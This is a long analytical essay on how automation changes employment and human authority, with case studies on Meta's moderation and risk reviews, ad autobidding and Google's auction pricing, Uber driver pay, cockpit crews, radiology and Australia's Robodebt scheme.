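An ordinary reviewer works through a queue and applies a detailed rulebook that someone else wrote. On one view, reviewers never held much authority, and replacing them changes employment far more than it changes control. They did not choose which posts to look at. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that Meta decided which posts would get no human review using criteria such as how serious a threat a post seemed and how far it was likely to spread. The company would not say how many reports went unseen.

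The effects of a management decision in early 2025 support this view. Meta narrowed its active search for violations to the most severe kinds, partly to reduce wrongful removals. Abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers on Facebook then tripled, according to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate summarized in OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026). This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as angrier politics, but no reviewer could have caused or prevented a change that large by deciding individual posts differently.

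Replacing reviewers also spares people from watching traumatic material. RMIT's newsletter mentions 140 former moderators at one contractor whom doctors diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Some Kenyan contractors earned $1.50 an hour for watching such material, according to Știrile ProTV. Few people would want to preserve those jobs only to keep a human involved in moderation.

However, reviewers do more than match posts to rules. Some of their work is perceptual, such as seeing that a stain on a wall is not blood, and a better model could take that over without anyone losing authority. Judging exceptions does involve authority, because a rulebook cannot anticipate every case. When a video of a beating might either glorify violence or document a crime, the reviewer who has to choose is partly deciding what the rule means, even if only for that post.

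Local knowledge matters for similar reasons. For example, users hide banned messages in combinations of emoji, which only someone who knows the code can recognize. Meta claims that its new systems keep up with regional code words and slang in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. But understanding jokes is harder than covering a language, and the employees' complaints are about how the systems handle jokes.

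In an open letter about TikTok's job cuts in Dublin, the union Data-CWU said the threatened jobs include specialists who write the rules, experts on local markets and languages, and staff who deal with the gravest dangers, such as child abuse. The union has an interest in stressing the jobs' importance, and NDTV Profit instead describes the main targets as AI data services and operations teams. If the union's list is right, TikTok is cutting reviewers who follow the rules and also people who could change the result for every post by rewriting them.

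Reviewers as a group also had some influence over every post, because their decisions trained the models. They did not have full authority, since no single reviewer could use this influence to obtain a particular result. But together they provided a steady supply of human judgments about new slang and new kinds of abuse. With fewer reviewers, a company gets fewer of those judgments and may be slower to notice that a model is out of date.

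Reviewers could also tell policy staff when a rule was producing absurd results. Știrile ProTV reports that a Meta employee tried several times to raise a problem with a particular moderation team, then discovered that the whole team was gone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the policy writers keep their formal authority but lose the subordinates who knew what was happening. Meta says that it continuously monitors its models and can correct them quickly, but monitoring misses the kinds of error that nobody thought to measure, which a reviewer can come across by chance.

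The claim that reviewers had no authority is well supported for contractors deciding ordinary posts, but much weaker for the specialists and for reviewers as a group.

Automation may also change who gets the blame. Arab48 reports that some Meta employees said AI had sometimes allowed the company to draw attention away from contested decisions about political content. They pointed to changes in Meta's algorithms after October 2023 that they said made Palestinian content much less visible. Meta denies enforcing its rules selectively by political affiliation or cause. If the employees are right, software has taken the place of the low-level operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, and people blame it for managers' decisions.

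### When software reviews the company's own conduct

Meta has also automated reviews of its own products. Before launching a feature, the company assesses whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread false claims. Until 2025, people did nearly all of these reviews, and a product could not reach billions of users until risk assessors had approved it.

Internal documents obtained by NPR that spring described a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that identifies risks and sets requirements. The team itself then verifies that it has met them. It can ask for a manual review, but people no longer review every project by default.

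Meta objected to NPR's account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said people write the rules that need no discussion in advance, for instance on deleting data, and a system applies them. Anything the system flags, or that the rules do not cover, goes to a person. He and NPR seem to be describing much the same process, but they disagree over whether a result counts as a human decision when people wrote the rule but nobody looked at the case. The lender's 6 percent cut-off raises the same question.

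Risk assessors at Meta lost the power to hold up every launch, and product teams gained a say in whether an assessor reviews their work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A company needs risk assessors because a product team's interests may differ from those of its users.

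The questionnaire adds to the problem because software can assess only what the team thinks to mention. EPIC, an American privacy organization, notes that a risk assessment can also lead a company to change course altogether when the risks outweigh the benefits. A system that produces a list of requirements seems less likely to prompt such a change.

There is a good case for automating part of this work. Protti (2026), Meta's compliance chief, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours on standard forms. Software can also spot a problem while engineers are still writing the code, when it is cheaper to fix. Protti says AI usually does a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy, but he also describes a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".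 He does not say what share of results the experts check or how often they overturn one. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects no person has assessed.

NPR reports that the new process covers projects including important updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people may share content. An engineer who wants to change how the moderation software treats every post may therefore need only automated approval, whereas a person outside the team previously had to agree. The European Union is a partial exception because, according to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data there. NDTV Profit reports that Meta announced job cuts in 2026 affecting about a fifth of its Irish workforce, but does not report how many of those employees worked on risk reviews.

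## Who decides which advertisement is shown and at what price?

Advertisers on platforms such as Instagram still choose their goal and budget, but software now makes most of the smaller choices, partly because autobidding saves advertisers work and partly because platforms withdrew some of the older options. One would expect advertisers to keep more control than users whose posts disappear, because those users pay nothing, while advertisers are paying customers who can count their sales and in principle take their money elsewhere.

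### From an open slot to a price

Someone searches for "weekend hiking", and the results page has room for one advertisement. A boot shop has offered $2 for a click and a tent shop has offered $3. The platform's model predicts a 3 percent chance that this person will click on the boot advertisement and a 1.5 percent chance for the tent advertisement. The auction software multiplies each bid by its prediction, which gives 6 cents per view for the boots and 4.5 cents for the tents, so the boot shop wins despite its lower bid.

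In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needed to bid to beat the runner-up. The boot shop's ad has a 3 percent chance of a click, so the shop had to bid $1.50 to match the tent shop's 4.5 cents, and it pays that $1.50 if the person clicks. In a first-price auction, it would pay its full $2 bid. Platforms widely use both first-price auctions and a generalized form of the second-price auction, according to *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (2022).

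If engineers retrain the model and the prediction for the tent advertisement rises to 2.5 percent, the tent shop's score becomes 7.5 cents. The shop then wins the slot and pays $2.40 for a click, although neither shop has changed its bid.

### Letting software choose the bid

With autobidding, the advertiser sets a goal instead of a bid. The boot shop might ask for $4 of sales for every $1 it spends. If a sale is worth $100 and the platform predicts a 2 percent chance that showing the advertisement will lead to one, the view is worth $2 in expected sales. Under the simplest rule, the platform divides that by four and bids $0.50. If the prediction rises to 3 percent, the view is worth $3 and the bid rises to $0.75 without anyone at the shop choosing the increase. If the true chance is still 2 percent and the shop pays its full bid, it gets only $2.67 of sales per dollar on such views, which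 it can discover only afterwards.

Real autobidding software is less restricted than this rule, because the target usually applies to the average return. In the standard version of the problem, the software buys as much value as it can while keeping that average at or above the target. For example, the shop might be able to buy one view for $0.30 and another for $0.60, each worth $2 of sales. The second view returns only $3.33 per dollar, but the two together return $4.44, so the software buys both.

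The owner might well have refused the second view. If a quarter of every sale is profit, the first view alone earns her 20 cents after the cost of the advertisement, while the two together earn her 10. The software followed her instruction exactly, which was to get as many sales as possible at an average return of four to one. That goal is different from making the most profit, and she may not have noticed the difference when she filled in the form.

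### What happens when every bidder is a program?

Economists have studied how much value advertisers lose as a group when all of them bid this way. They usually measure this loss with the price of anarchy. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) explains that this measure compares the total value advertisers get in an equilibrium, where no bidder can do better by changing only its own bids, with the total under the best possible allocation. For second-price auctions with return targets, the price of anarchy is 2, so advertisers together get at least half of the best possible total in any equilibrium.

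Automated bidding can lose almost half the possible sales. Suppose a boot shop and an oven shop each tell their bidding software to get at least $4 of sales per $1 spent on advertising. A package of ad views on a hiking site would bring the boot shop $40 of sales, and it gets the package for nothing because nobody else wants it. A package on a baking site would bring the oven shop $40 of sales but the boot shop only $1. The oven shop's software can bid up to $10 for it. The boot shop's software can bid $11 because it already has $40 of free sales. It wins and pays the oven shop's bid of $10 for $1 of extra sales, which leaves it with $41 of sales for $10, still above its target. Both programs followed their instructions, but total sales are $41 when they could have been $80.

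A minimum price of $5 on the hiking package would prevent this, because the boot shop would then have to spend $15 for its $41 and would miss its target. Such minimums, called reserve prices, are standard in practice, according to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), which studies how bidding programs adapt to one another over time. The seller sets them without input from either shop.

Other results depend heavily on the auction's rules. With two bidders, randomizing the outcome can improve on the guarantee of one-half. Budgets worsen the results and make even the standard of comparison unclear. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) proves that, with n bidders, the best allocation when a slot can be split may be worth n times the best allocation when it cannot. For example, ten advertisers might each value a slot at $10 but have only $1 to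 spend. Under liquid welfare, a common measure that counts value only up to what an advertiser can pay, giving the whole slot to one of them is worth $1, and giving each a tenth is worth $10.

Bidding programs may also never reach an equilibrium, since finding one is computationally hard even in simple cases. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) presents an algorithm that achieves at least half of the optimal liquid welfare on average without relying on an equilibrium, provided that all competing autobidders use it. Platforms are well placed to arrange this because most large ones supply the bidding software themselves. The same company can therefore write the programs that bid for the buyers, make the predictions those programs rely on and run the auction.

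These guarantees concern worst cases. They do not show how much value real auctions lose, and the loss may usually be much smaller than half.

### An audience that nobody chose

The same process also determines who sees an advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that Facebook's delivery could skew toward particular demographic groups even when advertisers targeted nearly everyone. The advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content each contributed significantly to the skew. The paper attributes the effect to competition and cost-saving in the auction, and to Facebook's own predictions of an advertisement's relevance to different groups.

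A limited budget could have this effect. Suppose an employer with $100 wants to show a job advertisement to as many adults in a city as possible. If other advertisers compete harder for women, a thousand views might cost $12 for women and $8 for men. Software that buys the cheapest views would get 12,500 views from men and none from women. With a much larger budget, it would run out of cheap views and start to reach women too. This could happen even though the employer wanted to include everyone, and without any engineer deciding that men should see the job first.

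The finding concerns Facebook in 2019, and the size of any skew today may differ. But the price effect can occur wherever software minimizes cost and some audiences are more expensive to reach than others. The employer cannot correct it by broadening the targeting, which already includes everyone.

### What can advertisers still set, see and veto?

Google's Performance Max campaigns use one budget to place advertisements across the company's channels, including search results, shopping results and video. Advertisers at first had few ways to refuse a placement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Performance Max Adds Brand Exclusions* (February 2023) reported that Google would let them exclude brands and that account-wide negative keywords were coming. A negative keyword keeps an advertisement out of searches that contain it, so a boot shop might exclude "ski".

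Excluding words from a single campaign was harder. In May 2024 advertisers still had to request this from Google on a form that recommended other features and asked whether they were willing to "allow Google AI to optimize as designed". In January 2025 Google made these exclusions available to all advertisers, as Akabas (2025) announced in *New controls and reporting improvements are coming to Performance Max*. *Google expands Performance Max asset/search term reporting capabilities*, in the trade publication Search Engine Land, described that year's changes as a response to user feedback. In 2026 Google also let advertisers exclude lists of their existing customers, according to its *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026*.

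| Matter | What the advertiser can do in Performance Max | What Google's software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Set a goal and a budget | The bid in each auction |
| Searches | Suggest up to 50 themes per group of advertisements; see search terms; exclude words and brands | Which remaining searches to compete for |
| People | Exclude age groups and customer lists | Which remaining people to pursue |
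| Channels | See how much each channel costs | How to divide the budget among them |
| Surrounding content | Exclude topics, without a guarantee | Where exactly the advertisement appears |

The reports matter as much as the exclusions, because an advertiser who cannot see which searches triggered an advertisement has to guess which ones to exclude. But a practitioner in Search Engine Land called the channel report frustrating because advertisers could do little within the campaign to act on what it showed, although they could change their bids or restrict a campaign to shopping.

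Google says in *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* that negative keywords are not always necessary because the software already looks for searches that perform well. That is reasonable if the advertiser's stated goal covers everything it cares about, but often it does not. For example, people who search for the boot shop by name are likely to buy, so the software is likely to bid for them. If 20 percent of the people who see the advertisement spend $100, the simple rule from earlier would bid $5 to reach each person, even though most would probably have visited the shop anyway. Google's *About brand exclusions* recommends excluding brand searches for this reason.

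Almost all of these controls are exclusions. They let a shop keep its advertisement away from an age group or a search, but they cannot ensure that it reaches anyone in particular, so they would not help the employer whose job advertisement went only to men.

Meta aims by the end of 2026 to let advertisers submit only a product image or web address and a budget. AI would then create the complete advertisement and choose its audience, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026* (2025) adds that the Journal relied on people familiar with the matter.

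Meta's Advantage+ suite already offers a fully automated, end-to-end option for advertisers who want outcomes such as sales or leads, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*. The AI business assistant was previously open to small businesses, and Meta says it helped lower their advertising cost per result by 12 percent. The availability of a fully automated option does not show how many advertisers use it or how much they still correct. Advertisers who supply only an image and a budget would hand over both the bidding and the writing of the claims that appear under their own name.

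### Google's staff and the price of a click

The people who still have considerable control over the auction work for the platform. In the search for "weekend hiking", the boot shop won with a score of 6 cents against the tent shop's 4.5 and paid $1.50 for a click. If an engineer changes the formula to raise the runner-up's score by 20 percent, the tent shop's score becomes 5.4 cents. The boot shop still wins but now pays $1.80, and it cannot tell whether the formula or stronger competition raised the price.

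The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has found that Google's staff raised advertising prices by adjusting the auction. In 2024, the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through exclusive distribution agreements. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies recalls that for years Google made text advertisements more expensive without advertisers noticing. The company raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's ordinary fluctuations.

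In trial testimony that the U.S. Department of Justice selected for its slides, Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising business, agreed that the company had "pricing knobs or tunings" that could affect search ad prices. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, was asked at the trial whether a monopolist could influence an auction by changing the algorithm, and he answered, "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer."

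Google also gave advertisers less control and less information. Before 2014, they could limit an advertisement to searches that matched their keyword exactly or nearly exactly. Google withdrew that option, which put more bidders into each auction and raised prices. In 2020, citing privacy, it cut back the information advertisers received about searches with few clicks. The court regarded both changes as signs that Google could ignore advertisers' loss of autonomy because it had no serious competitor.

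The Justice Department and a group of states asked the court to reverse both changes, but the court refused. It accepted that more data would benefit advertisers but found no convincing evidence that the data would increase competition. A Google executive argued that autobidding had largely removed the need for exact matching. The government's expert replied that keywords determine which searches an advertisement is matched with, while autobidding sets the bid.

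The expert's distinction is sound, because a shop may be glad to let software choose its bids and still want to decide which auctions to enter. But antitrust remedies are meant to restore competition, so a customer's loss of control does not justify one by itself, and the expert said only that exact matching "would be useful". Advertisers who want to make those decisions again will probably need a different kind of law or a strong rival to Google.

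The government did better on hidden price changes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report certain auction changes to the government plaintiffs and a committee of five technical experts. Google must also disclose each of these changes publicly or explain why it need not. The judgment left open which changes will count. Reporting all of them could have meant thousands of disclosures a year, which suggests how often Google's staff alter the auction. Google does not have to report experiments, even though they run on a fraction of its real auctions.

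The committee may inspect Google's source code and interview its employees, but it started slowly. According to a status report from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), negotiations over the agreements its members needed lasted from January to March. Even when the system works, advertisers will learn of a price change but won't be able to veto it. They can only bid differently or spend less.

The requirement may not survive. In May 2026, Google asked an appeals court to overturn the entire ruling, claiming that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

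### How many jobs has advertising lost?

Media buyers, who purchase advertising space for clients, once entered many of the bids that software now calculates. Yet US employment in advertising, public relations and related services fell only 1.4 percent, from 482,900 in August 2025 to 476,000 a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026). The article describes AI's effect as unclear and cites industry consolidation as another source of workers' concern. In the New York area, where many agencies have their offices, employment in the same fields stayed between 70,300 and 70,900 from March to July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026).

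These figures include public relations staff, who do not buy advertisements. EMARKETER's *Ad employment falls again* reports that advertising agencies alone had 218,900 employees in May 2025. That was close to the record of nearly 220,000 that Forrester's *A Booming Advertising Talent Market Illustrates The Belated Agency Transformation* gives for May 2022, although the similar totals could hide a shift from buying to other work.

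Brand Spur's *UK Advertising Agencies Record Largest Staff Exodus As AI Disrupts Industry Jobs* (2026) reports that the number of agency workers in Britain fell by more than 14 percent in 2025, from 26,787 to 24,963, but those numbers amount to a fall of only 6.8 percent. The 14 percent figure applies only to creative agencies, which design advertisements. They shrank by 14.3 percent, from 14,775 people to 12,659, according to more detailed figures from the same industry census published by the blog Winsome Marketing. The remaining agencies, presumably mostly those that plan and buy media, grew by 2.4 percent, from 12,012 people to 12,304.

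If autobidding had been the main cause of the British losses, media agencies should have shrunk first. Generative AI that writes and illustrates advertisements fits the pattern better, and nearly a quarter of agencies expected AI to lead directly to job cuts in 2026. But the census does not establish that AI caused the decline in 2025. Nearly 60 percent of departing staff resigned, and the figures do not show how often agencies chose not to replace them.

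## Where have employment and human authority moved in opposite directions?

The British agencies that probably do most of the media buying gained staff in 2025, although software already calculated most of the bids employees once entered. One year of small changes is weak evidence, but other sectors have longer records. Employment and authority clearly diverged in ride-hailing and in airliner cockpits, while in radiology neither declined. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, officials lost the power to check debts, and some may also have lost their jobs.

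Such different workplaces are easier to compare by picking one decision in each and asking who could change it in time to affect the outcome. The answer may differ for workers, managers and the public. Four selected cases can show that employment and authority can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

### What does a driver earn for one trip?

Uber's app matches passengers with drivers, who use their own cars. The company entered Britain in 2012. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of its drivers there at 100,000. Some of them would otherwise have driven minicabs, so the net gain in jobs is smaller than that. Uber treated its drivers as independent contractors until the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were workers.

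Uber drivers never set fares, but they used to know how Uber calculated their pay. The fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25 percent, so the driver received £30 of a £40 fare. In early 2023 Uber began to introduce dynamic pricing in Britain. Its software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed fares from drivers' weekly reports and forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Since about the end of 2024 drivers have been able to see Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of any one trip.

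British law gives people a right to copies of the data that companies hold about them. Binns and colleagues used this right to assemble records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Uber's average share was still 25 percent after the change, but its median share rose to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than half. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips. Adjusted for inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 per hour that drivers were working or available to work. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour.

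For Uber drivers, how hard pay became to predict is a better sign of lost authority than lower pay. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to estimate the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained about 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022, but a model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average. Drivers who had spent years learning which hours and areas paid well presumably could no longer rely on much of that knowledge. They may be able to learn the new pattern, since a model trained on trips from 2023 worked well for 2024, but Uber can change it again.

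Drivers can still refuse a trip, but by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, that right is worth less to someone who can't judge whether a better offer might follow. Some drivers also suspected that the software sent them fewer trips after a refusal. The audit did not establish this, and found only that drivers whose pay had held up tended to accept somewhat more trips. Uber can also close a driver's account, which ends the driver's work there without a conventional dismissal.

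The 258 drivers volunteered through a group that represents gig workers, so they may have more complaints than most drivers. The data also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. These weaknesses affect the pay figures much more than the conclusion about authority, because Uber's rules on who may see the fare apply to every driver.

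The drivers' authority went to managers at Uber. Software computes each fare, but the managers decided to separate fares from pay, hide the fares and forbid drivers to ask about them. Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver but before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 after the change. The public also kept some authority over Uber. The company changed some of its terms after the Supreme Court's ruling, although it still does not pay drivers for waiting between trips.

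If a firm's choices determine how much say its workers keep, workers at different firms should experience similar software differently. An earlier study of couriers at Wolt, a food delivery company, offers some support for this. According to Binns and colleagues, it found that the couriers considered Wolt's software less harsh than Uber's.

Information is similarly limited in the United States. *FairFare* (2025) collected trip records from drivers to help labor organizers. In those records, customers paid an average of $24.71 and drivers received $13.60 before tips, or 55 percent. Some of the rest went to fees, so Uber's share was less than 45 percent. As far as the researchers could tell, Uber does not publish when or where it changes its pricing models.

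### Managers who use the same kind of software

Software now also directs people in ordinary offices and factories. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents an employer survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*.

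The OECD lists 15 uses for such software, from scheduling shifts and tracking a worker's location to setting targets and punishing poor performance. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* reports that 90 percent of firms in the United States and 79 percent in Europe have these tools. Those figures include firms whose software only allocates shifts, so they make the practice sound more uniform than it is. The OECD found that tools that evaluate workers were highly common only in the United States.

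Many of the managers thought the software improved their decisions, but they also reported that accountability was unclear and that the software's logic was hard to follow. A manager who passes on a poor rating without understanding it is losing authority as well, perhaps to whoever configured the tool. The survey is weak evidence on this point because it covered managers' impressions but not those of the people they manage.

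### The flight engineer's seat

In many older airliners, a captain and first officer flew the aircraft while a flight engineer in a third seat monitored the fuel, engines, hydraulics and cabin pressure. From the 1970s, flight computers took over much of the engineer's work, and airlines could save weight and a salary by buying aircraft with two-seat cockpits.

Flight engineers made up about 25 percent of flight crews in the early 1980s but only 1 or 2 percent by 2002, according to The Dallas Morning News' *As 727s retire, so do their flight engineers* (2002). That year, American Airlines had three professional flight engineers left, one aged 70 and two aged 75.

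The exact number of lost jobs is harder to find. *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counts airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers together, for a total of 88,040. License counts are no more reliable. Carter (1988), in *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics*, counted 38,367 active flight engineer certificates in 1980 and 49,328 in 1987, although airlines were by then buying aircraft with no seat for an engineer. Many young pilots started their careers as flight engineers, which may explain part of the increase, and people can keep a certificate without using it.

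Unions delayed the move to two-person cockpit crews for years. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737, an aircraft designed for two pilots, in 1968 but had to fly it with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. That year President Reagan appointed a task force to settle whether two were enough. Unions told it that a third person relieved the pilots of some work in common but hard-to-predict situations and helped watch for other aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the workload and that a bored third person could distract the others.

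*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sided with the manufacturers and concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member. Jets with two-person crews already made 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, a year with no fatal accidents on scheduled passenger services in the United States. The task force did not claim that smaller crews had caused the good record. It also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

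The captain decides whether a damaged aircraft should continue, turn back or land at the nearest airport, as the captain did when the cockpit had three people instead of two. Under American rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft's operation and may depart from the ordinary flight rules in an emergency. The flight engineer's main function was to assist the pilots, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, so eliminating the position did not require reassigning command. The engineers lost both their jobs and their authority over the aircraft's systems. That authority passed partly to the pilots and partly to the people who designed the automation.

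Aircraft computers also limit the captain's authority in ways that are not in the rules. On Airbus aircraft with electronic controls, beginning with the A320 in 1988, the computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it beyond 67 degrees. Crews can disable these protections by switching off some of the equipment that provides them, but they would hardly have time to do so in the two or three seconds before a collision. Most captains would probably accept the protections, which guard against dangerous mistakes, but engineers set the 67-degree limit years before the flight.

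Automatic control took authority from captains in a much worse way on Boeing's 737 MAX. Its software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft might stall. In Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, wrong readings from one sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Both captains were formally in command and had switches that could cut the software off. But before the first crash, Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals. The second crew used the switches but then could not move the tail surface by hand at the speed they were flying.

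In 1981, McLucas and colleagues recommended that regulators develop procedures for examining how digital systems change the crew's role. The captain kept command after the flight engineer's position was eliminated, but how effective that command is in an emergency depends on what the manufacturer has built and what it tells the crew. The loss of practice that left the pilots of Air France 447 unprepared further weakened the captain's command.

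ALPA, the American pilots' union that once fought for the third crew member, now argues against flying with a single pilot, because a second pilot can catch the first one's errors or take over if the first falls ill. A captain flying alone would have the same formal authority but nobody in the cockpit to question a decision.

### Who signs the radiology report?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five to ten years. Since then, the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to the trade site Dark Daily. These models flag possible strokes and cancers, change the order in which doctors see scans, and draft reports.

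Radiology employment has grown anyway. The United States had 38,306 practicing radiologists in 2022, about 12 percent more than in 2010, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Relative to population, the gain was modest, from 11.1 to 11.5 radiologists per 100,000 people. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites data from the job site Indeed showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier, and an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

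Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper to produce, Fortune (2026) reports. Software reduces the need for staff if demand stays fixed, but demand for scans grew, in part because the population is aging. Fortune also argues that doctors who automate one or two tasks spend the time saved on their other tasks, and that the job will last until AI can do all of them. AI may eventually be able to do so.

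In American hospitals a radiologist still signs the report and can delete anything the software has marked or written. Europe has allowed at least one exception. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received certification there for software that reports chest X-rays by itself if it finds nothing abnormal, so no radiologist reviews or corrects those reports individually.

A doctor's signature proves only formal authority, since Cigna's doctors also signed the refusals they spent 1.2 seconds on. Radiologists work far more slowly than that, but they are also under pressure to speed up. If a radiologist reads 25 percent more scans in the same hours, each scan gets a fifth less time. A former radiologist told Fortune that doctors read more studies every year for less money per study and burn out. Nobody could tell from staff numbers whether radiologists had begun to approve drafts they had barely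 checked.

Hospital managers choose which software to buy and may decide how it orders the queue of scans, or let the supplier decide. A radiologist who can overrule the software on a scan may still have no say in how long the patient waited for someone to look at it.

### The debts that officials no longer checked

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits, some dating back to 2010. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

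The relevant decision is whether to send the recipient a debt notice, since an official with her payslips could have seen the mistake at once. Under Robodebt, the software sent notices without anyone checking them first. The government removed people from the process to produce as many debts in a week as the department usually produced in a year, according to Information Age. By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, reports LSJ, an Australian law journal.

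A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, later concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission also described the system as extremely rigid and unable to depart from its rules. Robodebt was able to take authority from officials using division by 26 rather than advanced AI, because nobody had the job of checking whether the answer made sense.

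The case is much weaker on employment. Software clearly took over work that officials had done, but it is unclear how many of them, if any, lost their jobs. Checking a year's worth of debts every week would have taken roughly fifty times as many hours as before, and the department would hardly have hired enough people to do it. Much of what the software did may therefore have been work that nobody would otherwise have been hired to do. Goldman's stock desk is a better example, because its market makers lost both their jobs and the power to set the prices they quoted.

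People kept authority over Robodebt's goal throughout. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government held ministers of the former government ultimately responsible. Those ministers could still have stopped the scheme, but the officials handling individual debts no longer had a chance to check them.

The public took about three years to overrule Robodebt. Heavy criticism had begun by the end of 2016, and the government gave up debts based only on averaging in November 2019. The Conversation credits activists, journalists, political scrutiny and legal aid. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. Knight Capital, which was losing its own money, stopped its faulty router in 45 minutes, whereas the people who received Robodebt notices bore the cost while critics fought the scheme. After the 2019 change, staff had to seek additional proof of a debt, so officials regained part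 of the authority they had lost.

### Where do trading, moderation and advertising belong?

How a case is classified can depend on whose authority we consider. For Uber's managers, ride-hailing increased both jobs and authority, while flight engineers lost both with the move to two-person cockpits. The table therefore lists whose authority each entry describes.

The classification of moderation is the most disputed, because ordinary reviewers may never have had much authority to lose, and some of their jobs went to people in other countries. The classification of trading depends on whether one counts the engineers who replaced traders, and the job figures come from one bank. In advertising, the employment trend differs between the United States and Britain.

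| Sector | Jobs | Authority | Reason for the placement | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | Grew | Drivers lost some to the company | Uber sets the pay and hides the fare | Partly: drivers never set fares, and some drove minicabs before |
| Airliner cockpit | Flight engineers disappeared | Captains kept command | The engineer only assisted the pilots | Partly: some automatic protections are hard to overrule |
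| Radiology | Grew | Radiologists kept it | Demand for scans rose, and a doctor signs | Partly: heavy caseloads could make the signature a formality |
| Robodebt | Unclear | Officials lost it until the rules changed | Software sent notices that nobody had checked | Yes, on jobs |
| Trading | Fell on the best-known desk | Traders lost single decisions; managers kept the goals | Software sets prices and sends orders | Yes, on jobs across the industry |
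| Moderation | Fell | Reviewers lost the power to judge exceptions; executives kept the rules | Software decides posts that people once reviewed | Yes, on how much authority reviewers had |
| Advertising | Roughly steady in the US | Advertisers lost much of it to platforms | Platform software sets bids and picks audiences | Partly: advertisers still choose the goal and budget |

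## Does control pass to machines or to small teams of engineers?

In one view of automation, control concentrates in the people who build and own a system, because their choices apply to every driver, clerk or user at once. When Uber hid its fares from drivers, for example, its managers gained the authority that the drivers lost. In another view, systems become too complicated or too fast for anyone to control, including the people who built them. When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned, the firm's staff lost control of its trading and nobody else gained it. Both views can be right about the same system, because someone who can change it may still not know what the change will do.

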